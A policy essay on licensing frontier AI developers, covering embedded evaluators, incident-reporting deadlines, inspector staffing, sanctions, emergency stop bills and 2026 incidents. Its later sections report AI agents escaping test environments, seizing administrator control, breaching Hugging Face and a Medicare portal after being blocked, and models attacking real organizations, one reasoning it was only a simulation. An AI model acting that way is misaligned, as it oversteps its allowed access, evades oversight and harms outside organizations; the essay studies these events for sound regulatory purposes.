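On 12 September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with employee-level access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic moved first, and by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

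A separate METR study that began in August shows how much redaction can matter. It produced the 1.9 figure for Anthropic, which compares the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

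A supervisor bound to secrecy would still need the full evidence, because insiders and outsiders can interpret it differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI approves the people and any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce wrote that its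 access was not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six Apollo people work inside OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting controls and whether models have tried to do so in internal use. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, though Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

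A licence could set these terms for every developer. The supervisor would choose the evaluators and decide disputes about access, and the company could ask for redactions only in the public version.

### Incident reports

Between inspections, a supervisor depends heavily on developers to report what goes wrong. American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of urgent events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and usually send a written report within 60 days. The deadlines for AI developers are much longer, and definitions of a reportable incident vary.

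| Text | Deadline | Theft of weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only if someone dies or is injured | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, within 5 days | If it leads to serious harm, or the model copies out its own weights |
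| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Yes, including unauthorised access | Yes |
| Anthropic's June framework | 15 days | Yes, including malicious changes | Only if someone dies or is injured |

The injury condition excludes the most useful reports, because a supervisor who learns that a model escaped its controls without hurting anyone has a chance to act before the next escape. The FRONTIER Act's definitions are the best of the five for this purpose.

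Inspectors must also look for incidents that a company didn't report. They could draw a random sample from its internal fault and security records and apply the legal definition of an incident themselves. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that number yet. An inspector with access to the internal records could have counted the incidents long before the lawsuit.

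### How inspection goes wrong

Auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

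Pollution is easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk, but random assignment and pooled pay could be used for both. The evaluators now inside AI companies are neither randomly assigned nor paid from a pool. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments. It relies on other funding and reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, but companies still decide whether to let it in.

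Qualified people are scarce, and the same few groups keep appearing. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

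Checklists can also lead inspectors to miss patterns. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been there throughout and knew that rust and acid deposits kept clogging equipment, but nobody recognized these as signs of the damage. An inspector at an AI developer who is ticking off access permissions and signatures could miss a pattern just as easily, so part of each visit should be done without a checklist.

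Every inspector is another person who could leak or lose a secret. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Inspectors should read documents on the developer's machines and take no copies. To check most record-based conditions, they need access logs and approvals, not the model weights. Someone who inspects several rivals could still carry algorithmic secrets between them, so a supervisor could assign each resident inspector to a single developer and bar former inspectors from working for that developer's competitors for a year or two.

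### How many inspectors

METR's study at Anthropic is a rough basis for estimating staff needs. The study addressed a single question. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is 27.5 person-weeks. The estimate below assumes 46 working weeks a year.

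| Work at one developer each year | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Two people, as at a nuclear plant | 2.0 |
| Filings and incident reports | One analyst | 1.0 |
| Annual inspection of records | Six people for eight weeks | 1.0 |
| Technical assessments | Four, each the size of METR's study | 2.4 |
| Total | | 6.4 |

Supervising five developers would take 32 people, and supervising ten would take 64. With 15 more for legal work, rule-writing, security and management, the supervisor would employ roughly 47 to 79 people. At an assumed $400,000 each, 79 people would cost about $32 million a year, or $3.2 million per developer.

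The technical assessments are the least certain item. METR described its main estimate as highly uncertain, so a supervisor might need twice as long for each assessment, which would raise the range to 59 to 103 people.

More staff would help only up to a point. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's London traders lost $6.2 billion. That was about one examiner for every 4,000 of the bank's roughly 260,000 employees. A developer with 5,000 employees and 6.4 inspectors would have one inspector for about every 780 employees, which partly answers Krell.

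A supervisor willing to take the developer's word for whether a model had crossed a threshold could skip the technical assessments and manage with 35 to 55 people.

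## Suspending and revoking a licence

When inspectors find a breach, the supervisor can warn the company, fine it, suspend its licence (stopping some or all of the licensed work for a time) or revoke the licence permanently. Each ground for a sanction needs its own proof, and the sanction must fit it.

### Eight grounds that need no model test

| Ground | What the supervisor must prove | A fitting first sanction |
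|---|---|---|
| False statement to the regulator | The statement, a company document that contradicts it, and who knew | A corrected filing and a fine, or suspension if managers knew |
| Unreported incident | When staff had enough facts, and that the deadline passed | A fine, and an outside search of the past year's records |
| Refused inspection | A lawful written request, and the refusal | A freeze on new training until the inspectors get in |
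| Stolen weights after neglected security | The theft, and a required safeguard that was missing | A freeze on new training and new copies of the weights |
| Breach of the company's own framework | The promise, and the record of what staff did | A written warning with a deadline |
| Unapproved internal deployment | Computing records of a model or agent working without approval | Loss of that agent's permissions |
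| Unfit manager | A court judgment, proven dishonesty or a record of neglected duties | Removal of the manager, with the licence left alone |
| Lapsed financial cover | The policy's expiry date or the size of the reserve | 30 days to replace it, with no new releases meanwhile |

Refusing an inspection is probably the most serious of these, because a company that keeps inspectors out can hide the other seven. It is also among the easiest to prove, and the company can end the sanction by letting the inspectors in, so a harsh first response is fair.

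Theft alone should not be a ground for suspending or revoking a licence, because punishing the victim would give companies a reason to hide thefts. If the company lacked a required safeguard, that failure is the breach, and the theft is a reason for a heavier sanction.

Proving that a filing was false is easier than proving that someone knew it was. An inspector might need an afternoon to show that a filing was wrong, but months of going through emails and interviews to show that a manager knew. The law should therefore set a lighter penalty for a wrong filing and a heavier one for a knowing lie.

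Record-based grounds can also serve as a pretext. A supervisor that thinks a model is dangerous but can't prove it might use a late insurance renewal as a reason to act against the developer. Courts sometimes detect this. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. It would help if the statute set a first sanction for each ground, so that a lapsed policy could not lead straight to revocation.

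### Notice and a chance to comply

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), before suspending or revoking a licence, an agency must tell the holder in writing which facts might justify the action and give the holder a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The Act defines a licence broadly enough to include a charter, a registration or part of a permit, so a freeze on training would probably count as suspending part of a licence.

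Under section 558(c), an agency can skip the written notice and the chance to comply if the licence holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Some courts treat gross neglect of a known duty as wilful. A company that hid a theft would therefore have no right to a chance to comply, while one that let an insurance policy lapse by mistake would.

The section also prevents an agency from letting a company's licence lapse by ignoring its renewal application. If the company applies on time, its old licence for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides.

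The Constitution separately requires a fair hearing, though not always before the sanction. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee him a prompt one afterwards. At a formal hearing, the agency normally has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not.

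Fines may take longer to impose than suspensions. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine someone for fraud in its own tribunal, because the defendant had a right to a jury. An AI supervisor might likewise have to go to court to collect a contested fine, but it could suspend a licence itself.

Under section 558(c), a company could fix each fault just before the deadline and then let it return. Congress could deal with this by making a warning count for three years, so that the agency would not have to give the company another opportunity to comply if it breached the same condition again in that time.

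### The stop powers in the 2026 bills

None of the main bills in Congress would let an official stop a developer for the eight reasons above. Most require a finding that a model is dangerous.

| Measure | Ground for stopping a developer | Needs a finding about a model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| Anthropic's October draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Yes |
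| SAFE AI Act outline | A model poses a "serious and immediate danger" | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has happened outside testing | Partly, because the finding is about what a system did |
| Sanders and Casar's bills | The system took more than 10^25 operations to train | No |
| A licence with the eight grounds | The company broke a condition | No |

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed power. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk would have to be in writing. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Before making the finding, the Secretary would have to apply any methods he has published for judging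 such risks.

He could act sooner with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. He would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too close, much as section 558(c) allows. The deadlines then run as follows, counting from the day the developer receives the order:

- **By day 10** the developer can ask for a hearing.
- **By day 40** the Secretary must decide, if the developer asked on the last possible day.
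- **On day 45** the provisional order lapses unless he has issued a final one.
- **By day 135** the final order lapses too, unless he renews it on a new finding.

If he doesn't issue a final order by day 45, he can't issue one later on the same facts, because a final order requires a provisional order still in force and he can't renew the provisional order on those facts. A slow department could therefore lose its power over a model it still considered dangerous. Developers also have grounds to object, because courts can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order, so a company could be shut for six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence.

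The finding behind the order requires a judgement about the model, but the order itself can be quite precise. The Secretary could make it depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so that a developer might resume work once it had, for example, moved the weights to an isolated network. An inspector could check from records that the weights had been moved.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident need no harm, while the government can act only on large events. Between the two, the government can fine developers. Rep. Trahan's office gives the maximum as $1 million per violation per day for the ordinary duties and $10 million for defying an emergency order. Oddly, the bill does contain conduct-based grounds for revocation, but only for the outside verifiers. A verifier whose plan turned out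 to be "materially misleading or inaccurate" would have to lose its licence, while a developer that published a misleading safety framework would pay a fine.

Anthropic's draft sets a similar standard. According to Reuters, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. This protects the developer better than the FRONTIER Act does, but the judge would still face the disputes over test scores that make the risk hard to establish. Baker Botts noted in November that no incident the leading developers had recently disclosed had caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. The standard concerns future risk and doesn't require past harm, but a judge would have no earlier case for comparison.

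The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) depends least on predicting what a model might do, because the Homeland Security Secretary could act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents are interference with an instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitor, and loss of control. Logs could show interference with a shutdown instruction, but concealment is harder to establish because the bill includes a system hiding its "intention", which nobody can read from a log.

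A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and he would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and a request he did not answer would count as refused. Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. Representative Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants the bill passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. His office acknowledges that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models.

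The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this standard relies on judgement rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power will have to define it under pressure. It makes the same objection to California's state recommendations of November 2026, which called for a power to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

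Sanders and Casar's companion bills would impose a pause without requiring a finding about any individual developer. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover every system trained with more than 10^25 operations, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. An official could apply that rule from training records, but it would stop careful companies as well as careless ones.

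A licence would not make the emergency powers unnecessary, because a company that keeps every condition can still build a dangerous model.

### How Anthropic lost and regained Fable 5

In June 2026, without any of these powers, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's new Fable and Mythos models using export controls, the rules that govern sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Mills says the department acted because researchers had found ways round the models' safety guardrails, and calls the restriction the first direct use of export controls on model weights. A January 2025 rule would have controlled some weights, but the Trump administration withdrew it before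 companies had to comply.

Export rules also apply when a foreign citizen inside the United States receives controlled technology, so a company with foreign staff and customers can't easily comply by blocking a few countries. Anthropic disabled the models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports Anthropic's account that access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also describes the block as temporary.

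Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended the restrictions and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. He adds that the developers do not think this approach is working, and apparently neither does the government.

The case shows how quickly the government can act and what protections a company lacks without a licensing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558(c), so Anthropic had no statutory right to notice or a chance to comply. The reported ground was also a weak reason to single out one company, because most competitors would share the test result it rested on. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

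Both federal drafts would limit officials' power to do this again. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to get around this by citing another reason, such as national security. According to Reuters, the draft from Anthropic, which had just lost two of its models for 19 days, would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Either clause could interfere with a licensing law. The FRONTIER Act would probably still allow a licence to be suspended over a broken condition, because the ground isn't catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's wording seems to block it, so Congress would need to write an exception.

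### What other regulators have done

American regulators have often stopped or restricted large companies because of how people there behaved. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the two working reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed shut for more than two years, and the commission later proposed a fine of $1.25 million. In 1979 it had shut five reactors at once because of a mistake in their earthquake calculations. Such orders are rare, partly because operators usually shut a plant themselves when the commission makes clear it wants them to.

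Revocation is faster in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a certificate with immediate effect if safety requires it. In October 2009 two Northwest Airlines pilots flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis because they weren't paying attention, and the agency revoked their certificates six days later. A person who loses a certificate this way has 48 hours to dispute that there was an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must rule on that dispute within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. The Kill Switch Act uses the same 48-hour and five-day limits but gives the review to the official who issued the order, which removes most of the benefit of a review.

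An airline's certificate is harder to revoke than a pilot's. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in May 1996, the Federal Aviation Administration did not revoke the airline's certificate. ValuJet agreed in June to stop flying and resumed flights at the end of September.

Since 1991, US banking law has attached automatic consequences to fixed capital ratios to remove the regulator's discretion. An undercapitalised bank must file a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on its growth. Once its tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, the regulator generally has to put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. Congress wanted these rules because regulators in the 1980s had let failing banks stay open.

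The rule's record is mixed. Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks failed. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that every bank that went through this process for falling capital and then failed in the crisis still cost the insurance fund money. Capital was a late signal of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until days before it failed, despite a long list of open supervisory findings. A fixed trigger for AI developers should therefore use something inspectors see early, such as the number of serious findings past their deadline.

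The closest precedent for a very large company is the cap on Wells Fargo's growth. In February 2018, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve cited poor governance and risk management, which examiners could judge without valuing individual loans. It lifted the cap in June 2025. JPMorgan Chase's assets grew by about 70 per cent while the cap was in place. Wells Fargo's customers kept their accounts, and in April 2020 the Federal Reserve loosened the cap so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

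The Federal Aviation Administration took a similar step with Boeing. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the agency limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

### An invented developer on the ladder

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has 5,000 staff, $20 billion in annual revenue and a licence that lets at most 170 people access its model weights.

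| Date | What happens | The supervisor's response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2028 | Inspectors find 240 people with access | Written warning, 60 days to comply | Live permissions |
| 8 May | 210 people still have access | Larkfield agrees to pay $1 million a day | Live permissions |
| 9 June | The number falls to 165 | The fine stops | Live permissions |
| 18 August | Larkfield discovers that an intruder has copied the weights through a former contractor's account | None, because Larkfield stays silent | Access logs, examined later |
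| 29 August | Larkfield reports the theft, eight days after the 72-hour deadline | Inspectors arrive the next day | The report and the logs |
| 31 August | Inspectors learn that the account should have closed in April | Immediate freeze on new training, with a hearing in September | Personnel files |
| 13 November | Emails show that the security chief delayed the report until a funding round closed | Suspension of new releases, removal of the security chief | Emails and interviews |
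| 22 January 2029 | Inspectors find a banned training run in an affiliate's name | Notice of intent to revoke | Chip and electricity records |
| 16 April | A hearing officer upholds the case | Revocation, and a supervised wind-down | The hearing record |

At $1 million a day for 32 days, the fine comes to $32 million, or 0.16 per cent of a year's revenue. The fine probably worked because the fault was cheap to fix.

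The March warning satisfies section 558(c) for the access limit. The August freeze relies on the safety exception, which is easy to defend after a theft. By November the supervisor can also use the exception for wilful breaches, but it still gives notice in January because a court would be more comfortable with a revocation that followed a hearing. The supervisor takes all of these steps without anyone having tested a model.

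The process takes just over 13 months, though. Frontier developers in 2026 replaced their best models every few months, so Larkfield could have become much more dangerous between the warning and the freeze. A supervisor could reasonably have revoked the licence in November, since hiding a theft from the regulator is about as serious as a record-based breach can be. But it would then have had far less time to prepare answers to the questions that make revocation hard.

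### The weights, the customers and the threat

After its licence is revoked, Larkfield still has the model weights on its servers. If its security duties are only licence conditions, revocation could end them just when the regulator has least reason to trust the company. Nuclear law avoids this problem. When a reactor closes permanently, its licence no longer authorises operation but stays in force until the commission ends it, and the owner must keep guarding the fuel. An AI statute should likewise provide that revocation ends the right to train, release and use models but not the duty to protect them.

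Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act bind affiliates and successors. They also apply to modified versions of a model and, unless the order provides otherwise, to later models trained largely on its outputs. Without such wording, a company could evade an order by moving its best model into a new subsidiary or distilling it into another model.

The second difficulty is that customers such as hospitals, software firms and government departments might have built services on Larkfield's models. The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve the weights and to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them. It would also require the Secretary to consider mandating backup systems or a return to an earlier version. Those measures would help if only the newest model were at fault, but much less if the whole company lost its licence.

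A company that knows the government depends on it may not believe the government would ever revoke its licence. Regulators also have reason to hesitate. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had about 85,000 employees when a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The firm gave up its accounting licences and collapsed, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to help the employees. Because the country has so few frontier developers, a mistaken revocation would also remove a noticeable share of the industry and send its customers to the remaining developers.

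### Freezes, caps, custodians and wind-down plans

**A freeze on training** hurts the company and spares its customers, because existing models keep running. If Larkfield spends $6 billion a year on computing for training, a 90-day freeze leaves idle chips that cost

$6 billion × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.5 billion,

about 16 times what a fine of $1 million a day would total over the same period. Larkfield could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers. A freeze is also bearable. Common Dreams quotes Amodei's statement in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A company that chooses its own moment loses less than one that has to stop halfway through a run, so this shows only that a delay of that length is survivable.

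A suspension that banned all training would also block the training companies do to repair safety faults. The licence could instead allow a small monthly total of training, say 250,000 chip-hours, which is enough for about 10^24 operations on B200 chips at half speed. A company could easily evade a limit on each run by splitting a large run into many small ones. An inspector could check the total from the software that assigns jobs to chips.

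A freeze suits failures of security and reporting, where the supervisor wants Larkfield to fix the problems before it creates something more valuable to steal. It does nothing about the model that Larkfield already has.

A growth cap would hold a company's training compute at the previous year's level. If competitors doubled theirs annually, a capped company would have half as much as an equal rival after one year and a quarter after two. Because the pressure builds gradually, the supervisor can impose a cap without fearing that the company will immediately collapse, which makes the threat more credible. Wells Fargo operated under an asset cap for seven years, which suggests that a company can also adapt to one. A cap suits slow problems such as weak management, but it would be a poor response to an intruder still inside the network.

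A custodian would take control of the weights from the company and keep the service running. Bank regulators often take over failed banks in a similar way. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation moved its business to a temporary bank and sold most of it within about two weeks. To keep the staff, it offered them 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. The custodian of a frontier model would also need to keep the company's engineers, who could quickly find other jobs.

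It is also unclear who could be the custodian. A rival developer would have the skills, but it would see Larkfield's algorithmic secrets. A national laboratory would have secure buildings but little experience of serving millions of customers. Temporary control can also last for years. The government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 and still controlled them more than 15 years later. A custodian makes sense for guarding the weights for a few months, but much less sense for running the company.

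A licence would require a **wind-down plan** from the first day. The plan would list the customers whom an interruption would harm most, the substitute each could use, and the staff who would keep released models running unchanged for a fixed period, perhaps 180 days. It would also state what happens to the weights. Selling them to another licence holder pays the creditors but leaves fewer, larger developers. Deleting them is safer, but an inspector could confirm only that the company had deleted every copy in its inventory, and other copies might exist.

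Large American banks have had to write such plans since the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, as not credible. An AI developer's plan could be just as optimistic, so the company should have to rehearse it. Bureau of AI recommends that companies document how to switch off each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what stops working as a result, and then run a live drill where they can. A supervisor could require a drill each year in which a few volunteer customers switch to their substitutes for a day. If most of those customers couldn't work, the supervisor would learn that it could not yet safely revoke the licence, and the company would have a deadline to fix the problem.

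## Trying the conditions on the incidents of 2026

Larkfield is invented, but four real events of 2026 can also test licence conditions that an inspector could judge without evaluating a model. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. In September OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after disappointing internal tests.

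Most of the dates below come from the companies' own reports. The dates for the Medicare incident come mainly from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged these into a timeline.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victims | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
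| Hugging Face breach | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, after warnings since May | 20 July | 21 July, though Hugging Face had reported a break-in on 16 July |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | During internal tests | No victims | 28 September |

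The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would cover both companies. But a duty that begins at release would not have applied to most of the Hugging Face attack, because an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of it. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the breach with METR, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model involved that customers could use, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

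### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI took the store offline, told the store's maker about the flaw and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

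An inspector could have found the June and July entries in the incident log without testing a model, but understanding them would have been harder. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and a visiting inspector might not have either. A fixed rule would have depended less on anyone recognising that significance. For example, the licence could have required a developer to stop a dangerous test whenever an agent got out of its test environment, and to notify the supervisor before restarting. Under that rule, letting the test continue after 27 June would arguably have been a breach, and restarting on 7 July without notice would certainly have been one.

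Conditions on agents that change training code would not have filled this gap, because these agents were taking a test. Reporting duties would have helped only a little. California's injury condition would have excluded the incident because it hurt nobody. If the discovery on 5 July had counted under the FRONTIER Act, its 72-hour deadline would have made OpenAI's report due on the evening of 8 July. That was more than two days before the attack but a day after the tests restarted.

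A freeze on hacking tests would have been the appropriate sanction. Suspending the whole licence seems excessive, since OpenAI found no effect on its products or customers' data and had itself stopped all training and use of the prototype by 25 July.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They are probably right, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws that a penetration test in the spring could have missed. A rule to stop the test needs a working alarm, though not perfect security. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

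In its August report, OpenAI wrote that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot although it was meant to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That looks about two hours slower than OpenAI had said it expected. The staff may have had a good reason, such as first judging the alert to be false, and an inspector could find out from timestamps and messages.

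### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure of its breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic halted all hacking tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that its models had gained access to real organizations in six runs. The most serious case exposed credentials and several hundred rows of live data. In another, a harmful software package ran on 15 real systems.

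The models were taking hacking exercises run with Irregular, a company that supplies such tests. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular is not a frontier developer, so a licence could cover this arrangement only by making the developer responsible for its contractors' test environments.

Reading test records at random would have been a poor way to find the problem. A sample containing a fraction *f* of the runs misses all six with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^6. To reduce that probability to 5 per cent, an inspector would have to read

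141,006 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) ≈ 55,400

runs, or 39 per cent of them. Trying to open an outside web page from each test environment would have taken minutes. Anthropic itself lists checking every route to the internet before testing, and monitoring the logs in real time, among the measures that could have revealed the fault sooner. A licence could require a signed record of both.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July, so it could have met a 72-hour deadline counted from 24 July. It is less clear whether it would have had to report them, because its instructions had told the models to break into a target, and a lawyer could argue that the company never lost control of the models. A reporting condition should therefore cover any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, whatever the model's instructions were. The tests had already been halted and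 the victims told, so a written warning and a deadline for fixing the test environments would be enough.

When the three models saw signs that a target was real, Opus 4.7 kept attacking, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison. An inspector could see from the logs what each model did, but only further tests could show whether newer models are more likely to stop.

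### Eighty-three days to an email

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. When the Medicare web portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

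The delay troubled the government more. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of what the company described as billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. If the FRONTIER Act's deadline had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, so OpenAI would have been at least 26 days late. Even a report sent on 15 August would have come 57 days after the intrusion, because the company took 54 days to record it.

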